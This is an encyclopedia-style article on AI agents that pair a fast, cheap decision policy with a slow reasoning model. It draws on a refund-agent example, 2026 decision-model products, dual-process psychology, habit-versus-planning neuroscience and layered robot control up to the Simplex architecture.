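# Fast policies backed by slow reasoning models in AI agents

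## What a fast policy with a slow backup is

A fast policy with a slow backup is an AI agent design in which a fast component that uses little compute makes the routine decisions, and a slower one that uses more handles the rest. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions in sequence, observing the result of each before taking the next. For example, a customer-service agent reads messages, looks up orders and issues refunds, while a coding agent edits files and runs tests. An agent's policy is the part that chooses an action based on the current situation. It can be anything from a few hand-written rules to a very large neural network.

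The slow component is usually a language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and produce them one at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, sometimes using thousands of tokens. The working makes it much better at hard problems, but it also costs more, since companies charge by the token, and adds latency, the delay between a request and its answer. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, put the response time of the leading language models at 3 to 329 seconds.

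A chat user can tolerate a delay of a few seconds, but an agent's delays add up across every step that depends on the one before. Jaloza (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, gave the example of an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 sequential decisions, which adds two seconds. By Almeida's figures, the same 20 decisions would take between one minute and nearly two hours.

### One turn of the loop

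AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a refund example by Allie Laabs of the company TypeSafe AI, in which a model estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. The running example here is a fuller agent on those lines, built by a hypothetical online shop. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and up to $100 without a person's approval. The agent can refund, ask the customer for more information, decline, or pass the case to staff. Each turn goes as follows.

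1. Observe. The agent collects the customer's message, the order record and a log of what it has already done on the case.
2. Propose. The fast policy picks one of the four actions and attaches a confidence to it, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Check. The gate, a rule that runs at every step, looks for triggers, the signals that open it. Here they are a confidence below 0.90, an amount over the limit, a payment call that failed, and a third exchange without progress.
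4. Act or escalate. If there is no trigger, the agent carries out the proposed action. If there is one, the agent passes the decision to the slow model together with the record so far. That is an escalation.
5. Hand back. The slow model returns its answer, the fast policy resumes control, and the next turn starts from whatever has changed.

The handover is the transfer of control and context between the fast policy and the slow model, in either direction. The escalation rate is the share of all decisions that go to the slow model.

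In a routine request, a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived six days ago with a cracked lid and asks for the money back. The fast policy assigns a probability of 0.97 to "refund". No trigger fires, so the code sends the money without running the slow model.

Another customer writes, "I was charged twice for my subscription." Microsoft (2026) used this message when announcing a model that can choose between departments such as billing, technical support and account management. Choosing the department is easy, but deciding what to do with the money is harder. The shop's records show two charges of $60, one of them still pending, and an older $20 refund to a card that has since expired. The fast policy gives a confidence of 0.48 to refunding, 0.31 to asking for more information, 0.15 to declining and 0.06 to passing the case to staff. Since 0.48 is well under the 0.90 threshold, the gate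 calls the slow model. The slow model checks the payment log and concludes that the pending charge is a temporary hold, which the bank will release by itself, and that the older refund failed. Its plan is to leave the second charge alone, reissue the $20 as store credit, and tell the customer when the hold ends. The fast policy carries this out, and the customer's reply ("credit is fine, thanks") is routine again.

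If the agent had refunded the $60, the customer would have received the money twice once the hold lapsed, and the next message in the conversation would have been about a different problem. A closed-loop test, in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next, can therefore expose failures that a list of separate test messages cannot.

### Four design choices

These systems differ first in their fast policy. Hand-written rules ("refund if the order is under $100, less than 30 days old and the customer ticked 'damaged'") take almost no compute to run and anyone can inspect them, but they cannot read a free-form complaint. An imitation-trained model is a small network trained to copy recorded decisions, either from human staff or from a slow model. It is quick and narrow, and it also copies any mistakes in those records. A small language model can read any message and write the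 reply, but it still works token by token. A decision model can also read any message, but it answers only by scoring a fixed list of options. Designers often combine these approaches. In Laabs's example, the model handles the part that requires understanding language, and code handles the dates and limits, where a rule takes less compute and is more reliable.

Low confidence and high stakes can open the gate before the agent acts, while a failed action or a lack of progress can open it only afterwards. A late trigger is fine for a search that found nothing, but less so for a payment that has already gone through. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), Biswaroop Palit, a vice president at the document company Box, described a confidence trigger. The software classifies business documents, sends them to the right next step, and passes the lower-confidence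 cases to human reviewers. Some gates use rank instead. According to AI Engineer, the recruitment company Jack & Jill scores 6,000 candidates for each job with a decision model and passes the top 2,000 to a second model for closer review, so the escalation rate is one third by design, however confident the scores are.

A gate is worth having only if it does better than the random-escalation baseline, which sends the same share of decisions to the slow model at random. If the shop's gate escalates 15 per cent of requests and does no better than escalating a random 15 per cent, the confidence figures contribute nothing.

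The slow model can return a single action, after which the fast policy resumes at once. It can also return a plan for several steps, as in the double-charge case. A plan saves further calls but no longer applies if the customer turns out to have meant something else. Or the slow model can return advice, which is added to the fast policy's input, and the fast policy still chooses the action. Advice works only if the fast policy can read it, which a set of hand-written rules cannot do.

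While the slow model works, the agent can wait, take some harmless action, or act on its best guess and correct course later. Waiting is easy for the refund agent, which can send a holding message and serve other customers during the half minute the slow model takes. An agent on a live phone call can't pause that long, and neither can a robot holding a full cup.

### Decision models

The decision model is the newest of the four kinds of fast policy to become a product. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) observes that most decisions in software are bounded, such as whether an email is spam, which of five tools an agent should use, or how urgent a support ticket is on a scale of 1 to 5. A text-writing model is awkward for these decisions because other software must parse the sentences it produces.

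A decision model takes two inputs, a body of material (the "state") and a set of typed questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types. A Choice picks from named options, a Score rates the material on a rubric, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) applies all three to one support ticket. The customer's payout has bounced for the third time that week, and they must pay two contractors by Friday. TypeSafe's model, Jev, gave a probability of 0.97 to the billing team, 0.89 to the customer needing a reply today and 0.07 to the ticket being a refund request. On a four-step frustration scale from calm to angry, it gave 0.66 to "frustrated" and an expected level of 2.34. That level fits a scale from 0 (calm) to 3 (angry) if the remaining 0.34 is on "angry": 0.66 × 2 + 0.34 × 3 = 2.34.

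The speed comes from the number of forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the input through the network. A language model needs one for every token it writes, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes in sequence. A decision model reads the input once and assigns each allowed option a raw score. The standard way of turning K raw scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities is the softmax function:

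p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

For instance, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 for "refund", "ask" and "decline" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Because the denominator covers only the listed options, the probabilities add up to 1 even when the right answer is missing, so a designer who forgets to include "none of these" will still get an answer. Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true in the narrow sense that it cannot return an answer outside the list, but it can still choose the wrong answer from the list.

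TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask only questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and to break larger ones into parts. For a startup pitch, developers would ask separate questions about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the scores with a formula in their own code. The model evaluates each question separately against the same state, so extra questions add almost no delay. However, the answer to one question cannot inform another, and the developer's code has to resolve any contradictions between them.

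Decision models are attractive as fast policies because a gate can use their probabilities directly. How useful those probabilities are depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. According to AI Engineer, TypeSafe aims to train Jev so that answers with a probability of 80 per cent are correct about 80 per cent of the time. If the model were perfectly calibrated, on average at most one in ten of the decisions that passed the shop's threshold of 0.90 would be wrong. With an overconfident model, more would be wrong. A threshold can also become less suitable over time, for example if the shop starts selling concert tickets and receives new kinds of complaints. Engineers call such gradual change drift.

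### From one product to a market

Decision models became a product category in about two months. TypeSafe AI announced Jev in early access on September 14, 2026. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on methods for training language models to follow instructions. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef as the next to appear, followed by OpenAI's Decisions API.

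OpenAI released its version in early October. Willison, who had already written a plugin for Jev, found the design very similar, with the same three question types, and noted that OpenAI's model could also read images (*llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, 2026). OpenAI moved the API from public beta to general release on October 22 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). By then a single request could include 400 questions, twice the earlier limit.

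Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 on October 9. It made the model by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an existing language model, to score options in a single pass, so a decision model need not be a new kind of network. Version 1.1, built on a different base model, Gemma 4, followed on November 18. Google launched Gemini Decision 1 on November 11. It evaluates 1,000 questions in one pass, according to *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026). It accepts 2 to 255 options for a multiple-choice question and up to 256,000 tokens of text, images, audio, video or PDF files, according to TrustList's *Gemini Decision 1* (2026).

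| Product | Price per million input tokens | Speed, by the maker's figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.042 | 70–500 ms from request to answer | Almeida |
| OpenAI Decisions API | $0.10 | up to 10 times faster than the same model, GPT-6 Luna, through OpenAI's general-purpose interface | Willison; OpenAI |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 and 1.1 | $0.042 (version 1.1) | version 1: 35 times quicker than GPT-6 Sol; version 1.1: more than twice as fast as version 1 | Jaloza; Microsoft |
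| Gemini Decision 1 | $0.10 | 150–250 ms from request to answer, of which 50–100 ms is computation | TrustList |

None of the four charges for output. The speed figures need some care because each maker chose its own comparison. Almeida's claim that Jev is 40 to 200 times faster is relative to the leading language models. On the support ticket above, Jevals timed Jev at 0.45 seconds and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small language model, at 1.38 seconds for a short written answer. That threefold difference is more relevant to a designer choosing between a decision model and a small language model. TrustList points out that Google's latency figures cover inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, a small part of what the model accepts. An agent's record of a long case can easily exceed 16,000 tokens.

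TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model". The name comes from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularised "System 1" for quick, automatic thought and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought. Roitman applies the terms to software, where a System 1 model maps an input to a structured decision in one or a few forward passes, and a language model that writes token by token counts as System 2. Here the terms are engineering labels for speed and cost, not claims about minds.

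Designers disagree about how to combine fast and slow computation. Some call the slow model only when a trigger fires, arguing that most steps are routine and that deliberating at length over each one wastes time and money. Others run the slow model continuously alongside the fast policy, because the fast policy may go wrong without any visible sign. Still others use one model and vary how much it reasons at each step, which removes the handover between two components.

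## When people stop and think

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over how fast and slow thinking fit together in people, and their competing theories resemble the three ways of combining a fast policy with a slow model. The human evidence helps with a problem in designing any gate, which is how a system can tell that a decision needs more thought before it has done the thinking. It can't show which agent design is best, because thinking uses different resources in people and in agents.

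### Three accounts of fast and slow thinking

Many of the experiments use puzzles like this one. A study includes 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers. A researcher picks one of them at random, and the only clue is that this person is strong. Is the person more likely to be an engineer or a boxer? "Strong" suggests a boxer, but there are 199 engineers for every boxer, so "engineer" is the better answer. Psychologists call this a conflict problem, because the intuitive answer differs from the one the numbers support. If the numbers are swapped, the clue and the numbers both favor "boxer", and the puzzle serves as a control.

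In the account that Kahneman popularised, "boxer" comes to mind automatically, and people give that answer unless slower reflection corrects it. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends this view and calls it default-interventionist. It corresponds to an agent whose fast policy acts by default and whose gate sometimes calls the slow model. On this view, most people get conflict problems wrong because reflection takes effort and they skip it.

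Steven Sloman proposed in 1996 that intuition and reflection run in parallel and compete when they disagree. An agent built this way runs the slow model continuously, so it needs no gate to start it. De Neys (2023) objects in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that this wastes effort on problems where the two would have agreed. Timing is also a problem, because if intuition waits for the slow answer, the person can no longer react quickly, and if it doesn't wait, the slow answer comes too late to prevent a mistake.

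Other psychologists deny that there are two kinds of process. Osman argued in 2004 that a single system could account for the evidence, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules. In their view, thinking varies only by degree, as it does in an agent that uses one model and varies how long it reasons. De Neys notes that a gate is still needed, because someone with only one kind of process must decide whether to stop at the first answer or keep thinking.

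Part of this dispute is about which features define each kind of thinking. Textbooks describe one kind as fast, effortless, unconscious and automatic, and the other as slow, effortful, conscious and controlled. Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that the features do not group this way. An experienced driver, for example, steers with little effort or awareness, but does so on purpose and can stop at will. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, but the standard theories allow only two. Forst and colleagues report a similar criticism, that speed and effort do not reliably separate intuition from deliberation.

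Evans and Stanovich concede much of this. Both had already stopped using the labels "System 1" and "System 2", partly because the names suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They define slow thinking by its heavy use of working memory, the small store that holds information while a person works on it, and by its role in imagining hypothetical situations. Differences in speed are typical but not part of the definition. *Only One?* (2013), a reply to them, objected that after these concessions their theory looks much like the single-process theory Evans and Stanovich were attacking.

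A more serious confusion for engineers is the belief that fast processes cause all biases and slow ones produce all correct answers. Evans and Stanovich consider this a fallacy, and later experiments have shown that it is far from true.

### Right at the first attempt

If reflection corrects wrong intuitions, people who end up right should usually have started out wrong. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) tested this with a two-response design. Participants gave an immediate answer to each problem, then saw it again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. The problems were eight puzzles like the one about the boxers and eight syllogisms, where participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Half were conflict problems. In a conflict syllogism, the conclusion might be believable but invalid, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are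 flowers."

It is hard to make sure that a person's first answer is intuitive. Bago and De Neys ran four online experiments with 419 people in total, using different safeguards. In one, they asked for the first answer that came to mind. In another, they set a deadline of three seconds, which they chose by timing 52 other people who only read the problems and clicked an option at random. That took 2.9 seconds on average for the puzzles and 2.6 for the syllogisms. In a third, participants had to remember a pattern of four dots while they gave their first answer, which occupied their working memory. The last combined the deadline with the dots.

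| Answers to conflict problems | Puzzles | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |

Among correct final answers, 74.8 per cent on the puzzles and 87.6 per cent on the syllogisms had been correct from the start. The share of people who were right both times did not fall under the deadline or the dots. Lucky guessing can't explain the result, because people were right both times on 91 per cent of control puzzles and 73 per cent of control syllogisms, far more often than on the conflict problems. People could still do a little reflection in three seconds, and De Neys accepts that no experiment can rule this out because the theory doesn't specify when intuition ends.

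The table also shows that extra time raised accuracy only slightly, from 33 to 40 per cent on the puzzles and from 46 to 48 per cent on the syllogisms. These figures probably understate how much reflection can help, because many participants may have repeated their first answer without reflecting. De Neys cites a large study in which time pressure and similar constraints cut accuracy on classic reasoning problems from 62 to 52 per cent, so thinking does help. But a designer who assumed that every hard-looking case needed the slow model would often run it when the fast policy already had the right answer.

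People were very confident when they were right both times, but also when they were wrong both times. They had low confidence in answers they later changed, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In another experiment, *Biased but in Doubt*, students solved 20 per cent of the conflict puzzles and 95 per cent of the controls, and their confidence was about 10 per cent lower on the conflict puzzles. They had some sense that something was off, but their confidence fell far less than their accuracy.

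### How a person notices the need to think

De Neys points out that the usual account, in which reflection checks intuition and takes over when it finds a conflict, is circular. A person can't discover that "boxer" conflicts with the considered answer without first working out that answer. Adding a third system to compare the two doesn't help, because it would still have to wait for the slow result. A quick, low-effort check doesn't help either. If it is enough to reveal the right answer, the slow reasoning was unnecessary, and if it isn't, it can't reveal the conflict.

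His solution is to let the fast process detect the conflict by itself. The two-response results make this possible, since they suggest that intuition often produces the considered answer as well as the tempting one. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and De Neys defines uncertainty as

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two competing intuitions. Two intuitions of similar strength make U high. When U passes a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation then strengthens or weakens the intuitions, for example by suppressing one of them, and the person stops once U has fallen back below the threshold. It can also push U up. Someone who looks for a reason to favour "boxer" and finds none will trust that answer less, which brings the two intuitions closer together and prolongs the thinking.

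The formula works on the online shop's refund agent if we use the agent's probabilities as strengths. In the double-charge case, the two leading options had probabilities of 0.48 and 0.31, so U is 0.83. In the cracked kettle case, refunding had a probability of 0.97 and the runner-up had at most 0.03, so U is at most 0.06.

De Neys calls this a working model and lists its gaps. One is that two feeble intuitions of 0.1 each give the same U as two strong ones of 0.9 each. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the feeble pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But a new problem that prompts no intuition would then score 0 and never trigger any thought, while the simpler formula scores it 1. An agent should escalate exactly this kind of problem, but a decision model's probabilities may not reveal it. The softmax function keeps only the differences between raw scores, so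 scores of 3, 1 and 0 produce the same probabilities as −7, −9 and −10. If low raw scores mean that every option is a poor fit, the probabilities won't show it.

Not everyone accepts the theory behind the formula. In *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023) welcome De Neys's criticisms but see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation. They would treat reasoning as a decision that weighs several cues. Dewey defends a narrower form of the older view, in which intuition might produce a response that only deliberation can select. Even on these views, a person needs a signal that takes little effort to tell them when to keep thinking.

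### What recruits control in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for such a signal in simpler tasks. In the flanker task, a person sees five arrows and presses a key for the direction of the middle one. If the display is < < > < <, the outer arrows prompt a left press and the middle arrow prompts a right press, so for a fraction of a second the brain prepares both. Botvinick and colleagues proposed in 2001 that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, monitors this kind of conflict. They measured it as the product of the competing responses' activations, weighted by how strongly the responses inhibit each other.

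With a weight of 1 and made-up activations of 0.6 for "left" and 0.5 for "right", the trial above has a conflict of 0.30. If all five arrows point right, the activations might be 0.05 and 0.9, giving a conflict of 0.045. High conflict leads the brain to focus more tightly on the middle arrow, which helps mostly on the next trial, when the outer arrows distract people less. A gate could copy this by requiring more confidence for a few steps after a near-tie.

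People who answer cognitive control tasks correctly have not necessarily corrected a wrong first answer either. *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow* is a two-response study of the flanker task and the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. It found that when people's final answers were correct, their first answers, given under time pressure and memory load, were often correct too.

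Conflict shows that something is wrong, but not whether fixing it is worth the effort. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen addressed this in 2013 with the expected value of control:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The signal is a candidate instruction to exert control. *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* explains that it has an identity (which task to favour) and an intensity (how hard to try). The sum is the average value of the outcomes expected if the brain sends that signal, and the last term subtracts the effort. On this theory, the brain chooses the signal with the highest EVC.

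Suppose a Stroop trial pays 10 cents for a correct answer and effort can be measured in cents. With no extra control, a person is right 70 per cent of the time and earns 7 cents on average. Moderate control raises accuracy to 90 per cent and costs 1 cent, for a net 8 cents. Intense control raises accuracy to 95 per cent but costs 3 cents, for a net 6.5, so moderate control is best. If the reward rises to 50 cents, the three options net 35, 44 and 44.5 cents, and intense control becomes the best choice. Decision theorists use the same kind of comparison to derive a threshold for thinking.

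People adjust their control to what is at stake. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that they tend to speed up when good performance earns a reward and become slower and more careful when mistakes carry a penalty. One patient with damage to the anterior cingulate could not report which Stroop trials were harder, though healthy people could, which fits the idea that the region tracks difficulty. But researchers disagree over whether its activity reflects control or learning, and *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* challenges an earlier experiment that had supported the learning account.

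### Habit and planning

A separate line of research began with rats. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a tray for a food pellet. The experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rat still presses the lever when no food arrives. After moderate training it presses much less, so it seems to have the pellet in mind. After extensive training it keeps pressing out of habit.

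Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with two controllers that both aim for as much reward as possible. They linked planning to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and habit to the dorsolateral striatum, deep inside it. In their model:

1. The planning controller learns a map of the task: which situation each action leads to, and which situations end in reward. To value an action, it searches forward through the map.
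2. The habit controller stores one number for each action in each situation, its expected long-run reward. It updates that number from the stored value of whatever comes next, without recording what the reward was.
3. Each controller keeps a probability distribution over an action's true value. The variance, or spread, of the distribution is its uncertainty.
4. For each action, the controller with the smaller variance supplies the value.
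5. The animal chooses among actions with softmax probabilities, so it usually picks those with higher values.

Spoiling the food immediately changes the planner's values, because its map includes the pellet. The habit controller's stored values don't change until the rat tries the action again and experiences the new outcome.

Early in training, the planner is more certain than the habit controller, because each new observation immediately affects its estimates throughout the map, while the habit controller passes information back one step at a time. But Daw and colleagues assumed that every step of search adds some error, and a lever press is one step further from the food than a visit to the tray. With long training, the habit controller therefore becomes more certain about the lever, while the planner remains more certain about the tray. With two actions and two kinds of food, the rat's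 experience is spread more thinly, and the planner remains more certain even about the lever. Experiments with rats show the same pattern, though Daw and colleagues call the evidence about the tray less persuasive. Brain damage studies also support the division between the two controllers. Rats with damage to the habit region still change their behavior when the food is spoiled, even after long training, while rats with damage to parts of the planning network do not, even after moderate training.

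Uncertainty here means ignorance. If the planner knows that a lever pays out exactly half the time, it has no uncertainty about the lever's value, even though it can't predict the result of each press.

The model explains which controller should be used, but it doesn't save any planning. The planner's variance is computed during its search, so the search has to run before the uncertainties can be compared. Daw and colleagues suggest searching part of the way and comparing uncertainties at each stage to decide whether to search further or use the stored value.

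Later work estimates reliability from past mistakes instead. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty tested this in 2014 by scanning people's brains as they made two choices in a row to win tokens. The experimenters varied how predictably a choice led to the next situation, and whether tokens of any colour paid or only those of one colour. Activity in the lower side of the prefrontal cortex and at its front tip tracked how reliable each controller's predictions had been. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* found overlapping activity on the right side when people weighed advice from others against their own experience.

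*Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* uses a model of this type to study obsessive-compulsive disorder. The model estimates the planner's uncertainty from its errors in predicting the next situation, and the habit controller's uncertainty from its errors in predicting reward. It then gives more control to whichever has been more reliable. Checking past errors takes far less computation than running a new search.

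The planning and habit controllers are less separate than the 2005 model assumed. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that people's choices reflected both controllers, and so did a signal in the striatum that researchers had attributed to habit alone. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, found that people planned more as a task grew more complex, but fell back on habit when it was both complex and unpredictable. An agent with a confidence gate would usually escalate such cases to the slow model instead.

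### From brains to agents

Conflict is the easiest of these signals to transfer to AI agents. The gate can measure it by the gap between the fast policy's two leading options, without calling the slow model. This works only when the fast policy gives some weight to the right answer. People acquire such competing intuitions through schooling and practice, which make once-effortful skills automatic. A single hand-written refund rule gives only one answer, and a network that copies staff decisions will have a competing answer only if the records contain similar cases.

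Uncertainty transfers less well, because a single probability mixes ignorance with chance. Suppose the shop's fast policy gives a probability of 0.5 to "this customer wants a refund". Perhaps half of the customers who send this message want a refund and half want a replacement. The slow model can't know which this customer wants either, so the agent should ask. Or perhaps the message is unlike anything in the fast policy's training, and the slow model may well do better. Recording past errors separately for the fast policy and the slow model on each type of request, much as the later brain models do, would help to tell these cases apart.

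The expected value of control suggests that a gate should consider the stakes as well as confidence. A dispute over a $2,000 laptop would then go to the slow model even when the fast policy is confident enough to handle the same dispute over an $8 mug. A person who deliberates about one thing has less attention for everything else, and De Neys's objection that the parallel account is wasteful depends on that limit. A slow model on separate hardware takes nothing away from the fast policy, so running it all the time may be practical, though his point about timing still applies.

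People also have an advantage in the handover between fast and slow thinking. In De Neys's model, deliberation acts directly on the intuitions that triggered it, so doubt can fade as the person thinks. A slow model that returns a single action leaves the fast policy's network unchanged. Unless the agent adds the slow model's reasoning to the fast policy's input, the policy's uncertainty may be just as high at the next turn, in which case the gate will escalate again.

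## Reflexes and planning in robots

Robot designers faced the problem of combining fast and slow computation in the 1980s. Their problem was harder than an online shop's, because a robot may be moving while its planner computes. Over the next two decades, engineers in robotics and aviation developed several designs that resemble today's agents. They also developed one called Simplex, which reverses the approach by trusting the simple component and guarding against the complex one.

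### Planning before moving

Early mobile robots worked out a whole plan before they moved. The best known is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Such a robot built a model of its surroundings from sensor data, a planner searched the model for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and an execution program ran the sequence. Engineers call this design sense-plan-act. It suited orderly surroundings, which Shakey's builders provided by using evenly coloured, carefully lit walls and blocks painted a different colour on each face.

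*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how some sense-plan-act robots failed. These robots were in effect agents with a slow model and no fast policy. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if one step went wrong, the robot carried out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because someone had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

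### Brooks's layers

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a controller divided by behavior instead. Each layer connects sensors to motors. A higher layer can take over, or subsume, the role of a lower one, so Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture. He built and debugged the lowest layer first, then added others on top without altering it.

- Level 0 avoids contact. It treats every obstacle that the sonar detects as a repelling force, adds up the forces and moves the robot away when the total is large. A separate module halts the robot if something is dead ahead. Two people could herd the robot through a doorway by walking towards it.
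- Level 1 wanders. It picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, bends it to allow for the repelling forces, and sends the result to the motors in place of level 0's command.
- Level 2 explores. It looks for a corridor of free space and steers towards the far end, and its headings replace the random ones from level 1.

A higher layer affects the robot only while it is sending signals. If it sends none in time, the lower layers keep controlling the robot, so it doesn't have to wait in danger for a decision.

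Sometimes a sonar error placed level 2's goal behind a wall, and the layers worked together to recover. The robot drove up to the wall and stopped, because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. One level 2 module checked whether the robot had been idle for a few seconds and, if so, started a search for another corridor. This is a lack-of-progress trigger, like the refund agent's third exchange without progress, and it works without diagnosing what went wrong.

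Brooks listed eight levels, up to reasoning about how objects behave, but the 1986 robot got only as far as level 2. The most ambitious later robot in this style, Herbert, looked for soda cans in an office and brought them back. According to Gat, there is no record of Herbert completing the whole task without a mistake, and no subsumption robot has matched it since.

Long tasks are hard for this design because the right action often depends on what has already happened. A robot at a doorway should go in if it is looking for a can and leave if it is carrying one, but its sonar readings are the same in both cases. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who tried the architecture in 1991, also found that the higher layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force them to redesign everything above it.

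### Three layers

At least three groups then arrived at similar solutions independently. Each kept the fast reactions, put a slow planner back in, and added a third component to connect them. James Firby's 1989 thesis has the earliest description. Firby's middle component stored several methods for each task, with notes on when each one applied, and tried another if the first failed. Gat gives the layers these names and limits:

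| Layer | Job | What it stores | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs feedback loops, such as following a wall | Almost nothing, and only briefly | A fixed time limit per cycle, short enough for stable steering |
| Sequencer | Chooses which loop to run, and responds when one fails | A record of the past | Quick compared with changes in the surroundings, so no searching |
| Deliberator | Plans routes and interprets complex images | Predictions about the future | Slow enough that the robot may change behavior several times before a result arrives |

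"Fast" and "slow" here are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. If the surroundings changed slowly enough, the controller itself could do the planning.

Gat tested a design of this kind, called ATLANTIS, in *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* (1992). Its sequencer starts the planner, can stop it early, and treats its output as advice. The planner runs in parallel and never holds up the robot's reactions. One test used Robbie, a prototype Mars rover that moved at about two metres a minute. Robbie had three places to visit and no map. It recalculated its direction about three times a minute, or about every 70 centimetres. On the way to its second destination, its cameras detected new obstacles, and the planner advised visiting the third place first.

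In a simulation, the same design ran for over 20 hours in total, collecting rocks and photographing moving "martians". In one run, the planner calculated that fuel was too low to collect the last rocks and advised a return to base. An obstacle the cameras had missed then blocked the way, and the lower layers steered around it without the planner. Gat reports that the system could still control a robot with the planner removed. An agent that waits for its slow model whenever a trigger fires lacks this safeguard, so an outage at the slow model's provider would block its hardest decisions.

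Three-layer control became the standard design for mobile robots during the 1990s. NASA used a related layered system, Remote Agent, to run the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for two days in May 1999.

### Detecting one's own failures

The sequencer can recover only from failures that the robot detects. Gat credits Firby with the principle of cognizant failure, under which designers accept that algorithms on real robots will fail but make sure that they almost never fail undetected.

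Detection matters because a robot can try another method only if it notices that the last one failed. Suppose a robot has three ways to pick up a cup, each of which fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If it detects every failure and tries the next method, all three fail only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If it misses one failure in ten, each method has a 27 per cent chance of a detected failure and a 3 per cent chance of an undetected one, after which the robot carries on without the cup. The overall failure rate rises to about 6 per cent, and adding more such methods could not bring it below 4.1 per cent (0.03 / 0.73).

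Gat describes how these checks worked on Alfred, a robot that entered a contest in 1993. When Alfred followed a wall, a smooth surface could deflect the sonar and make the wall seem to vanish. Alfred ignored such readings at first, but stopped if it travelled two metres without a valid one. When it detected a possible wall, it tried to follow it for two metres, since furniture would end sooner. The controller steered away from an obstacle on one side, but if the obstacle was straight ahead, it had no basis for choosing a side and left the choice to the sequencer. Alfred was the only robot to finish the contest's maze event, and one person had written all its contest code in three days.

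Alfred's checks relied on physical evidence from outside the algorithm. Software agents often lack such evidence. For example, a payment system reports success whether or not the customer was owed the money, so the agent has to rely on the fast policy's own confidence.

### Simplex

Detecting a failure after it happens doesn't help if the failure is a crash. Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* set out a design for such cases, the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

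Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Bubble sort is slow but provably correct, while a second program is much faster but too complicated to prove correct. The system runs the fast program first, but the program can only rearrange the items and must finish before a timer runs out. The system then checks that the result is in order. If the result is late or wrong, the system uses bubble sort instead. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, whereas bubble sort can take about 500 billion. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a person could even do the fast program's job.

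A steering command is harder to check, because nobody can quickly prove that it is the best one. Simplex checks something easier, whether the simple controller could still save the situation after the command. It has three parts:

1. A complex, high-performance controller proposes each command.
2. A simple controller, which engineers have verified in advance, stands by.
3. A decision module carries out the proposed command if the simple controller could recover from the result, and otherwise hands control to the simple controller.

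The states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe form the recoverable region, R. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it formally. Let f(s, u) be the state that follows state s after command u, and let β(s) be the simple controller's command in state s. Then R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R.

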